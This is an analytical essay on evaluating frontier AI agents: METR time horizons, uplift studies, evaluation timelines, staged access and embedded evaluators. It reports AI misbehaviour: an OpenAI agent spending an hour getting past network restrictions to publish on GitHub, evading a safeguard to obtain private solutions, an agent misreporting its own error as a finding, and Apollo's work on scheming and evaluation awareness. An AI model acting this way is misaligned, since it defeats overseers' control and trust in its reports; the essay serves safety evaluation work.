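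The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. People sometimes ask for things nobody could deliver, such as a fix for a fault in another team's system. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but an employer's records still include them. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to finish 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible at every length, even a perfect agent has no 80% horizon. Removing an assumed 15% from OpenAI's October figures roughly doubles the 80% horizon, from 16 minutes to 33, but raises the 50% horizon only from about 2 hours 15 minutes to 3 hours 30 minutes. Nobody has measured the true share, but giving experienced staff a sample of failed requests would provide an estimate.

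The hours may also refer to different people's time. METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own software. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who already knows the code, a three-hour task there might take one of METR's contractors 15 to 54 hours. That alone could explain the 12-fold gap at 50%, even if the agents were equally capable, but only part of the gap at 80%. Witkin sees the slow newcomers as a reason to distrust METR's horizons. An employer who thinks in terms of staff time should convert the horizons to staff hours before using them.

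METR notes that results on its more expensive tasks are closer to OpenAI's figures. We would expect this if cheap automatic scoring had selected the kinds of work agents do best. This selection effect may well persist because, as Newsroom America notes, reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm. For example, it may take months to learn whether a new research direction was the right choice.

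### An office's own tasks

Epoch AI avoided the problems of delegation by setting the tasks in advance and judging the results as it would judge an employee's. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe the test, which grew out of a colleague's attempt in February to automate their own job. It covers five categories of work that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and requires a model to gather context and use tools.

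The graders use a rubric that lists the requirements a human employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October, the two best of the six models tested, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

In an office, work that meets 65% of the requirements goes back for revision. The missing 35% may be the hardest part, because models can suggest promising research directions more easily than they can turn them into experiments someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a main finding about the models' abilities. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic in Epoch's style, it produced a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples to follow. Models did better on coding and data analysis,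 where the requests were more specific.

In November, Hong reported results for Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None met the standard for an employee, although the first two led Epoch's own index of benchmark results. This is good evidence that a model can lead the benchmarks without being an adequate employee. It's weaker evidence that agents can't do any of Epoch's work, because Hong and colleagues remove a task once a model can do it. They had already dropped basic chart-making, which Fable 5.1 usually gets right on the first try and which Epoch has partly automated. If they keep removing the easiest tasks, models may fail the remaining ones for years while agents take over more and more of Epoch's work. Epoch could make this progress visible by also publishing the share of all tasks, past and present, that it has handed over to agents.

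Paid projects provide a similar check outside the AI industry, and agents are improving quickly on them too, from a very low level. For the Remote Labor Index, people judge whether an AI's work on a project is at least as good as that of the human who did it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a success rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, against 2.5% for the best agent when the index first came out. Opus 4.6, whose software horizon METR put at about 12 hours, had a success rate of 4.17%. The newer models also had better scaffolds, so the rise is not due to the models alone.

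### How much faster people work with an agent

Most of the value of agents today comes from people working with them, which the horizon doesn't measure. An agent that fails every task when left alone may still save its user hours, while one that finishes most tasks may save no time because its work takes so long to check.

Evaluators call the gain in people's output uplift. The obvious way to measure it is to assign some tasks to be done with AI and others without. METR's first such trial, in early 2025, found that experienced developers took 20% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Becker and colleagues at METR then began a second trial with newer tools, but concluded its results were unreliable, mainly because so many developers refused to work without AI. If those who gain the most refuse most often, the trial will understate the gain. Tasks were also hard to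 time because some participants ran several agents at once.

METR's pilot with the fine-tuning script avoids the problem of refusals because no participant has to work without AI. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match eight hours of work with Opus 4.6. METR counted only active human time, not hours in which an agent worked unattended. The 1.8-fold gain therefore accounts for the time people spent giving instructions, reading results and correcting mistakes, which a horizon does not include.

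The pilot's result doesn't show how much sooner the work was finished or what the computing cost. The script's running time is also easy to measure, so the pilot tests cooperation but not work with vague goals. METR could repeat it with a research question and have experts judge the reports without knowing which model each person had used. One task and a pilot are too little to support a general figure, but this design should become more useful as fewer people are willing to work without AI.

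A company's output offers another route to uplift. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) asks what this implies for research as a whole, using a standard formula from economics in which output depends on two kinds of work, coding and everything else. If coding used to take a share *β* of researchers' time, code output has grown by a factor *M*, and the other work hasn't sped up, total output grows by

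*U* = *M*^*β*

With *β* at one half and *M* at 8, *U* is √8, or about 2.8. *U* is much smaller than *M* because code is only half of the job. If AI also writes nearly twice as many lines as a person would for the same function, as an earlier METR trial very roughly suggested, *M* falls to about 4.4 and *U* to about 2.1. Because code has become so easy to produce, researchers may also be producing code that barely helps. Kwa's estimate is about 2.5, but others at METR disagree.

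Even if *U* is estimated correctly, AI progress speeds up by less than this factor, because research also needs computing power. In one rule of thumb that Kwa cites, progress grows with the 0.55th power of researchers' output when computing power stays the same, so an uplift of 2.8 would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.8. Agents can provide this uplift without finishing long tasks alone, so a developer whose agents score badly on unassisted work could still be moving much faster than before.

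### Which mistake is worse for safety

For a decision about release, understating what a model can do on checkable tasks is usually more dangerous than overstating what it can do on messy ones, because several of the abilities that worry evaluators most involve checkable tasks. An attacker, for example, can see whether a break-in has worked, and can ignore failures and try other targets. A manager would stop using an agent that produced usable work only 13% of the time, which was OpenAI's March success rate for tasks of four to eight hours. But at that rate, an attacker who tried 20 independent targets would have a 94% chance of at least one success.

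Low success rates in an office shouldn't reassure anyone about cyberattacks. In October, OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help, but two of the company's models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. OpenAI's researchers weren't trying to find the most their agents could do, and had no reason to spend a large token budget on a task they could easily fix themselves.

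Overstating ability on messy work can also do harm, especially when a developer relies on agents for its own safety work. Suppose the experiment with the undersized token budget had tested whether a new model was dangerous. The agent running it would have reported that the model often failed, and a developer who trusted the report might have released a model it should have held back. The developer would have understated the new model's ability because it overstated its agent's judgment.

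Messy work also affects forecasts of how soon AI could take over AI research. If agents can't choose good experiments, people remain a bottleneck, and a forecast based only on the checkable benchmark will give too early a date. That error would mostly lead developers to take precautions before they are needed. Waiting to take precautions until agents can pass as employees is much riskier, because the uplift figures suggest that research can speed up well before then.

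## Fitting the evaluation into the time before release

A developer can base precautions on an evaluation only if the results arrive before the decision. METR says the roughly 1,000 runs used to estimate a model's time horizon should in theory take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. Most of that time is spent on work before and after the runs, and on repeating runs that went wrong.

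### Which steps can overlap

The attempts are independent, so an evaluator with enough machines and a high enough limit on calls to the model can start all 1,000 at once and wait for the slowest. The longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take people about 30 hours. An agent five times as fast would need 6 hours for one of them, so finishing all the attempts within a day is a plausible target.

Some checking can begin before all the runs have finished. Software can search the record of each run for reward hacking as soon as that run ends, and reviewers can start on the records it flags. Someone can also repair a broken task while runs on other tasks continue.

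The remaining steps have to happen in order. Evaluators can't choose a scaffold until they have access to the model and have seen how it behaves. They shouldn't start the test runs until they have settled on the scaffold, because changing it later would mean rerunning the whole set. They can't calculate the horizon until reviewers have decided which passes count.

A faulty task found late can delay the evaluation by minutes or days, depending on the fault. If only the scorer was wrong, the evaluator can rescore the saved work. If the instructions were wrong, the agent did the wrong job, and the evaluator has to repeat every attempt at that task. Extra staff can speed up the review, but they can't make a rerun finish sooner.

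### A 200-hour task on the calendar

METR's newest suite has tasks that would take a person about 200 hours. An agent five times as fast would need 40 hours per attempt. Runs of about this length already happen. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its new model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (write it in a form a computer can check).

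If a server crashes in the last hour of a 40-hour attempt and nobody has saved the agent's work, the evaluator has to wait another 40 hours. Longer attempts are more likely to fail this way. If the chance of a crash were 1% in each hour, about 6% of 6-hour attempts would crash, compared with about 33% of 40-hour attempts.

With six attempts at each of 20 such tasks, about 40 of the 120 attempts would crash once, 13 twice, 4 three times and one or two four times. Each crash would waste 19 hours on average, so the last result would arrive after about five days, although an attempt without a crash takes less than two.

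Saving the state of the machine every few hours avoids most of this loss, because the agent can resume from the last good copy. It doesn't help with a fault that was there from the start, such as a missing file that the agent needs only at the end.

Elicitation is harder to speed up, because each trial depends on what the evaluators learned from the one before. METR had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1. If a window of that length starts on a Monday, it covers 12 calendar days, and an evaluator with 40-hour tasks might spend them like this:

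| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Set up access and try the model on short tasks |
| 3–4 | Try a scaffold on long development tasks |
| 5–6 | Repair the scaffold and try again |
| 7–8 | Run the whole test set in parallel |
| 9–10 | Rerun attempts that failed for technical reasons |
| 11–12 | Review the records |

This invented schedule has room for one repair to the scaffold and one round of reruns. Reviewers can keep reading after access ends, but if they find that the agent exploited a loophole in a long task, they can't retest the same model with the loophole closed.

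If an evaluator short of time leaves out the long tasks that haven't finished, the result can change a great deal. METR at one point put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Lee (2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task might have moved that estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

Paying for faster text generation can shorten an attempt. Anthropic sells a fast mode for its new model that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly, at twice the price. If an agent spent all 40 hours generating text, fast mode could cut the attempt to 16 hours. If it spent half that time waiting for programs to finish, the attempt would still take 28 hours. Machine-learning research involves a lot of waiting because the agent has to train models to find out whether its ideas work.

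### Why tasks and human times have to come first

A person who works 40 hours a week needs five weeks for a 200-hour task, or about 776 hours from the first Monday morning to the last Friday afternoon. An agent that works five times as fast finishes in 40 hours, about a twentieth of that time, because it also works through nights and weekends. Hiring a second person gives the evaluator a second measurement after five weeks, but doesn't produce the first any earlier.

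Even if the evaluator had a suitable person ready and started timing them on the first day of a ten-business-day window, the result would come three weeks after the window closed. Lee doubts that METR could easily find experienced programmers for tasks lasting several weeks, since many would have to quit their jobs to make time.

The calculation works even if the person attempts the task after the agent. An evaluator can run the agent before release, record whether it passed, and add the human time a month later. This is a sensible way to improve the published figure, but whoever decides on release in the meantime has only an estimate of the task's length, which may be badly wrong.

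The task has to be ready before the timing starts, because changing it afterwards may invalidate the measured time. Evaluators will probably still have to repair some tasks during the access window, when a stronger model finds new shortcuts. They are more likely to manage this if they aren't also writing new tasks.

In June 2026, METR didn't have enough hard tasks ready. It gave Claude Mythos 5 a minimal set that it hoped would quickly place an upper bound on the model's abilities. The model did too well for the set to provide one, and METR concluded that it would need to develop more ready-to-use hard tasks to set a bound through testing alone. Nobody could have designed, checked and timed a set of week-long tasks before that evaluation ended.

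### How a suite ages while people build it

Tasks that take six months to build are designed for weaker models than the ones they will test. If the best horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows over that time by a factor of

2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

The factor varies widely across METR's interval for the doubling time:

| Time to build the tasks | Growth at 4.9 months per doubling | At 3.6 months | At 2.1 months |
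|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 6 months | 2.3-fold | 3.2-fold | 7.2-fold |
| 12 months | 5.5-fold | 10-fold | about 50-fold |

Suppose designers start work on a task suite when the best horizon is 27 hours, and they make their longest task 200 hours, more than seven times that horizon. When they finish six months later, the best horizon is about 86 hours. If the suite became unreliable at half the length of its longest task, as Time Horizon 1.1 did, it would stay reliable for less than a month after they finished it.

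METR's TH2 is in a better position than this example because it was ready when the best public horizon was still 27 hours. METR presumably began work on it when horizons were considerably shorter.

To get a full year of use from a suite that takes six months to build, designers have to plan for 18 months of growth. That is five doublings, from 27 hours to 864. By the same rule of thumb, their longest task should take about 1,700 hours. That is ten months of full-time work for one person, so the designers couldn't time anyone on it during the six-month build.

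This problem gets worse as horizons grow. The best horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, and a person can do about 625 hours of work in that time. Once the horizon passes 625 hours, it will double before one person can finish a task as long as the horizon. If the present trend continues from a 27-hour horizon in September 2026, the horizon will reach 625 hours in about January 2028. After that, evaluators would have to rely on estimated task lengths for the strongest models, or measure something other than task length.

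Adding a few tasks every month would help more than replacing the whole suite every year, because the suite would always include recent tasks. Evaluators could also time people on long projects they are doing anyway, which would save the cost of a separate attempt. But those people usually know the project already, and few such projects come with a scorer.

### Release dates and measurement dates

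METR's public record for 2026 shows that models were often released before they were measured. METR publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR is willing to stand behind the figure. It warns that it may publish a measurement long after starting it, and that it may skip some releases.

| Model | Release or announcement | METR publishes a horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 4 February 2026 |
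| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 8 May 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5 | By May 2026 | Not by September 2026 |

GPT-5.2's time horizon estimate appeared one day before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR later put at about twice as long. Someone relying on published horizons would have had an up-to-date picture of the best public model for only one day.

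The table makes METR look slower than it was with Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR tested an early version during a limited window in March and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* dates the announcement to 7 April, so the public waited a month for a result that METR had, at least in rough form, before the announcement. Anthropic gave the model only to a limited set of partners, so the delay mattered less than it would have after a general release.

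Although METR's chart has no figure for GPT-5.5, the UK AI Security Institute reported results on the model's cyber abilities in May. METR says it has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations that people will use to assess risks from autonomous AI. But readers of its chart couldn't tell whether any of the three unmeasured models would have set a record.

The longest gap began on 8 May, when METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment and colleagues published results from the new suite on 20 November, 196 days later. At 3.6 months per doubling, the best horizon would have grown to about three and a half times its length. During those months, METR had to give its views on several new Anthropic models without a published suite that could measure them.

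### The evaluations of autumn 2026

METR published its summary on Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. On 22 September, METR (2026) published another on Claude Opus 5.5, after ten business days of access and tests on five tasks. It dated its observations on a third model, Mythos 5.2, to 23 September. One team doing full horizon evaluations of all three models in turn would have needed at least three to six weeks.

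For Opus 5.5, METR asked whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Evidence on the second question comes from the developer's records and staff, so evaluators can investigate it before they have access to the finished model, which saves time during the access window. METR didn't check Anthropic's compliance with a particular threshold or assess the model's alignment.

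Information from the developer can also replace tests that an outside evaluator has no time to run. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire about the model's capabilities and the controls on it, and made a staff member available for an interview. METR treated these as its main evidence and its own tests as a supplement. An outside evaluator could not have run that many benchmarks in ten business days and also studied long tasks.

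The evaluation of Mythos 5.2 followed a similar pattern. METR tested an early snapshot through Anthropic's programming interface, and drew on a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR was uncertain, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic published the final text of the summary in its system card, the document that accompanies a new model. METR posted the text on 9 November, the day Anthropic announced Mythos 5.2 and 47 days after the date of METR's observations.

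By then METR had also published a report, on 5 November, that assessed AI research at Anthropic using much more internal information. The Mythos 5.2 summary refers readers to that report for METR's broader view, and the snapshot appears there as "Model 3 Early". The release evaluation is therefore older and based on less evidence than the report, which someone who reads only the release documents could easily miss.

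Whether developer-supplied evidence is good enough depends on the kind of evidence. An outsider can repeat a benchmark run later and catch a false or careless score. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist". The answers helped METR interpret its own measurements and made it more confident that they weren't misleading.

Staff opinions are much weaker evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the model couldn't easily do an entry-level researcher's job. METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

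The small sample is the easiest of these faults to quantify. If 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, as many as 17% of their colleagues could still disagree. A larger survey would fix this, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that most of the staff share. In METR's 2025 trial, for example, developers wrongly believed that AI had made them faster.

METR's review also shows how late outside scrutiny can come. It is dated 8 May, three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and a month after it announced the next, much stronger model.

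### How ability can rise after the test

Developers often keep training a model after giving evaluators a snapshot. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the early Mythos Preview it first reviewed and the final version. Results from the early version were therefore too low for the model that Anthropic's partners received.

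Nobody has published a typical rate of improvement between snapshots. If snapshots improved as fast as successive record-holding models, 47 days would add about a third to the horizon. The model might improve much less after a snapshot taken near the end of training, though a late round of reinforcement learning could add much more.

Better scaffolds and larger budgets can raise the measured horizon without any change to the model, so the horizon can keep rising after release. Anthropic cut its prices when it introduced Mythos 5.2, so users can give the agent more tokens for the same money. In the UK AI Security Institute's security tests, a larger budget made the strongest models' horizons about seven times as long.

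Gains from different sources can multiply. Suppose a later snapshot adds a third to the horizon, a better scaffold adds a quarter, and a larger budget doubles it. Together they make the horizon 3.3 times as long, which is about six months of progress for the best public model on METR's trend.

An evaluator can account for the budget in advance by testing several budget sizes and checking whether the score is still rising at the largest. Later snapshots require another test, but it can be much shorter because the scaffold is ready and the broken tasks are fixed. For example, the evaluator could rerun 20 tasks that the early snapshot passed about half the time, with six attempts at each. If the runs take a day, the result could be ready within two or three days.

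Such a check would catch only a large improvement. With 120 attempts on each version, the difference between their success rates has a margin of error of up to 13 percentage points. If the curve is as steep as GPT-5's was, doubling the horizon raises the success rate on these tasks from 50% to 64%, which is just enough to notice. Lengthening it by a third would add only 6 points, which the evaluator could easily miss.

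### What a quick test can rule out

A short test can still be useful, because ruling out an ability can take much less evidence than measuring it. This works best for abilities that matter only if they are reliable. If an agent fails 3 of 20 attempts at a kind of task, its success rate is almost certainly below 98%. An agent with a 98% success rate would have less than a 1% chance of failing at least 3 of 20 attempts.

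The same 20 attempts are weak evidence that an agent can never do something. Even if it fails all of them, its true success rate could be as high as 14%, which is enough for an attacker with many targets.

METR saw Mythos 5 occasionally misread subtle instructions and make poor choices on an open-ended research task, and judged that the model was probably unable to "fully and reliably" automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. A few failures can support that claim, especially since the results and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic also suggested an advance in line with the trend. METR still said that a more confident assessment would need more time, evaluations and information from the developer.

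A quick test can also rule out an ability that is far beyond the model. METR concluded from its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from an AI copying itself outside human control. When OpenAI developed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a few months later, METR could check whether that conclusion still applied. It estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (interval 75 to 350 minutes) and found no change to the model's architecture, training incentives or access to tools that would make the risk much greater.

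How long such a finding stays valid depends on how far the agent is from the dangerous ability. Suppose the danger begins when an agent has a 50% chance of completing a 160-hour task. That is 4.8 doublings above 350 minutes, the top of the interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, agents would reach that level in about 17 months. If the test had underestimated the horizon by a factor of seven, as a small token budget did in the security tests, they would reach it in about seven months.

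Mythos Preview was much closer to the 160-hour threshold. The top of its interval was 55 hours, only 1.5 doublings below the threshold, or less than six months of progress. An underestimate by a factor of seven would put it well past the threshold. With GPT-5's slope, even an agent with a true horizon of 55 hours would complete a 160-hour task 29% of the time, compared with 6% for an agent at the top of the interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A test good enough to clear GPT-5.1-Codex-Max therefore couldn't have cleared Mythos Preview, even if it used the same tasks and was run just as carefully.

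These margins also depend on steady progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from a chart that Anthropic's capability scores were about 153 for Opus 4.6 and about 161 for Mythos Preview. An 8-point gain had previously taken roughly six months, but this one took two. A developer that had allowed six months before the next full evaluation would have waited too long.

Several small advances can also use up a margin. METR's evaluations of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 both relied on background from its *Frontier Risk Report* of 19 May. On the recent trend, the best horizon would have roughly tripled between that report and METR's more thorough assessment of 5 November, even if each new model had looked like a modest advance on the last.

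In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) raises a similar worry about Anthropic's biology tests. Expert graders estimated that the work teams produced with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed that this modest improvement was unlikely to have crossed a dangerous line, but doubted that the method would give warning before a later model crossed one. Comparing each new model with the last fully evaluated one, as well as with its immediate predecessor, would at least show how much of the original margin is left.

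## Deciding on release when testing is unfinished

Even a completed set of tests can miss something important. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. When OpenAI gave its own staff limited, monitored access, the model did things that the company's pre-release evaluations had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access.

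In one incident, the model was working on the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model. It had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the competition's rules required entrants to submit on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the competition's rules, spending about an hour getting past restrictions that should have kept it off the outside network, and then published its result. Earlier models had given up when they reached those restrictions.

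In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself, and worked around a safeguard. Each step could look acceptable on its own. OpenAI's controls mostly approved or blocked single actions, so they were poorly suited to catching a harmful sequence.

Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to keep following its instructions during long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it until the user has looked at it. OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One of those was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop, but it timed out, so the low rating was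 partly due to luck. The replay was also a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards around these incidents. OpenAI saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access.

### Longer tests or more tests

A test that stopped after half an hour, or as soon as the agent reported that it was blocked, would have missed the GitHub incident. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so a model that obeys a rule for the first ten minutes may break it in the tenth hour. These are good reasons to make some tests as long as the runs people will ask for after release.

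They don't show how long a test needs to be. OpenAI doesn't say how long the tests that missed the problem were, and length may not have been their main fault. Even a week-long test would have missed the GitHub incident if it had contained no conflicting instructions. The run in that incident was itself an evaluation, but it was meant to measure research ability.

Internal use also adds a lot of running time. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong on average once every 1,000 hours, however long each run lasts. A hundred hours of testing would have about a 10% chance of catching it. If 200 employees each ran the model for five hours a day, they would have a 63% chance of seeing it on the first day. Because the rate doesn't depend on run length, the developer would need more total hours of testing but could keep each test short.

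OpenAI could find out which explanation fits by checking how far into its run each incident began. If most began within the first hour, a larger number of one-hour tests might have caught them. If most began after ten hours, catching them would have required long tests.

### Staged access

OpenAI's approach is a form of staged access, in which a developer first gives a model to a few people under close monitoring and lets more people use it if nothing goes badly wrong. The developer learns how the model behaves on real work, which no test fully reproduces, and can withdraw it while few people depend on it.

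Withdrawing a model doesn't undo what it has already done. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other competitors had seen it, and six later record entries cite it. Claude Opus 4.7 made one of those entries while the company Prime Intellect was evaluating it on the same competition. Opus 4.7 found the leaked method and used it, so a result that escaped from one company's test improved the score of another company's model. The leak was a harmless training trick, but stolen credentials or a working cyberattack would have been much more serious.

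A first stage without incidents is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If nothing goes wrong in *n* hours, the true rate of incidents could still be as high as about 3/*n* per hour, at 95% confidence. After 10,000 hours without an incident, the rate could therefore still be 3 per 10,000 hours, which would produce 3,000 incidents if a general release led to 10 million hours of use. This calculation also assumes, optimistically, that the monitor misses nothing and that the public will use the model as employees did.

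Monitoring takes work and interrupts users. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its safeguards conservative and has since been tuning them to interrupt people less. A developer should also decide in advance which kinds of incident will make it withdraw the model. Otherwise it will have to decide while customers are waiting and will be tempted to treat each incident as an exception.

### Tests on earlier snapshots

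Testing can also start sooner, because training produces a series of snapshots and evaluators can test one while the developer continues training. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that outsiders should do this. Apollo tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developer didn't intend while hiding those goals or the model's abilities.

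Apollo argues that testers can't detect scheming in a finished model if the model is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure for anyone to predict what it would do in other situations. Earlier in training, the model may be worse at choosing when to misbehave, and its reasoning may be easier to follow. For example, a model might write openly about gaming its training at one stage and later stop writing about it without having changed its aims. Someone who tested only the final snapshot would find nothing. Apollo is very uncertain but thinks scheming is probably easier to detect during training. Nobody has yet found a model that schemes persistently outside an experiment, so nobody knows whether the proposed tests would work.

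Testing earlier snapshots saves time because the tests run during training, while tests on the final snapshot delay the release for as long as they last. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that in April 2026 the organisation tested a representative final snapshot of GPT-5.5 along with earlier ones.

This arrangement gives the evaluator access to some of the developer's most valuable secrets. In the least intrusive version, the evaluator sends the developer a fixed set of tests and gets back the records of the runs. The evaluator learns more by querying the snapshots directly, because it can use each answer to choose the next test, and more still by inspecting the training data. Apollo thinks a developer can protect secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, by keeping all the work on its own computers and limiting how much data leaves them. An idea that can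 be stated in a sentence is much harder to protect, because the evaluator can't unlearn it.

Apollo also wants developers to record what they changed during training, and why. If staff notice alarming reasoning in a snapshot, training the model once on nicer-looking reasoning may be sensible, but doing so repeatedly could teach it to produce reassuring text whatever it is going to do. The tests OpenAI built from its incidents carry a similar risk, because a pass means less once a developer has trained a model to pass. OpenAI reports that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use, which is the right thing to check, but it gives no numbers.

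A good result on an early snapshot doesn't show that the final model is safe to release, because the final model may be considerably stronger, as Mythos Preview was. A bad result is more useful because the developer can still change the training. AISI suggests testing whenever the risk is likely to have risen, such as when a model in training beats the previous best on general benchmarks, when the developer connects a released model to new tools, or when someone else publishes agent software that improves the model's performance. Testing would then continue after release, which a single deadline doesn't encourage.

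### A margin on the measured horizon

When there is no time for more tests, a developer can act as if the model were stronger than it measured. Suppose danger begins at a time horizon of *T* hours. The developer goes ahead only if

*h* × 2^(*m*/*d*) × *e* < *T*

Here *h* is the measured horizon, *m* is the number of months until the next full evaluation, *d* is the doubling time in months, and *e* is an allowance for error. At METR's central doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, in three months. The table starts from the horizon of 27 hours that METR measured for the best public model and uses the invented danger threshold of 160 hours from the previous section. The last column sets *e* to 4, which combines a factor of two for errors in the human times and a factor of two for users who give the agent a larger token budget.

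| Doubling time | Growth in three months | 27 hours becomes | Highest measured horizon that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 months | 1.5-fold | 41 hours | 26 hours |
| 3.6 months | 1.8-fold | 48 hours | 22 hours |
| 2.1 months | 2.7-fold | 73 hours | 15 hours |

A model with a measured horizon of 27 hours fails in every row, even though its horizon is only about a sixth of the threshold. The allowance for error matters more here than the growth rate. A factor of four isn't excessive, because in AISI's security tests a larger token budget alone made the strongest models' horizons about seven times as long.

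The doubling time in the growth term describes how quickly one record-holding model replaces another. A released model doesn't improve at that rate on its own, so the term belongs in decisions that also cover later snapshots or similar models, as METR's assessment of GPT-5 did. For a single finished model, the developer can leave the term out and concentrate on *e*.

Calculating a margin is free and immediate, but applying one will sometimes hold back a harmless model. It also leaves some chance of success. If the measurement was exactly right and the success curve is as steep as GPT-5's, a model with a 22-hour horizon would complete about one in six 160-hour tasks. Nobody has established what *T* should be for any real danger, so a developer that dislikes the result can argue for a higher threshold.

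No margin would have helped with OpenAI's GitHub incident, because the company already knew that the model could work for a long time. It was surprised by how the model used that ability. A margin only protects against underestimating how much a model can do, so a developer also needs evidence about how the model will behave.

### Evaluators inside the developer

Outsiders have usually tested a model through an interface shortly before its release. Embedded evaluators work inside the company, with nearly the same access as an employee. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final snapshot comes too late or reveals too little.

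Some of the worst outcomes could happen during internal deployment, often long before release. A misaligned model might run copies of itself inside the company without permission, or interfere with the training of its successor. Apollo says that testing the final snapshot of a model couldn't have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

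Many risks also depend on the systems and people around the model. An outsider with access only to the model can't find out whether the company's monitors cover every place the model runs, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm.

Apollo's remaining reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model with this ability might behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. In May 2026, Apollo found that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had examined before. Apollo therefore wants external evaluators to have deeper access, including to a model's internal workings (Apollo Research, 2026). According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a report from the policy institute IAPS, outside evaluators currently lack the time and access they need for rigorous tests.

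Embedding evaluators in the company deals well with internal deployment, since they are there when it begins. It helps less with evaluation awareness. The evaluators can study records of ordinary use, in which the model has less reason to suspect a test, but they still need to recognise any problems in those records.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is the most substantial published example so far, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes it in detail. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. METR held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

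METR based its estimate of a twofold speed-up mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

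An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, so readers need the rest of the evidence to understand why METR settled on two. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This protects readers by showing them how much they are taking on trust, but they still can't check the reasoning.

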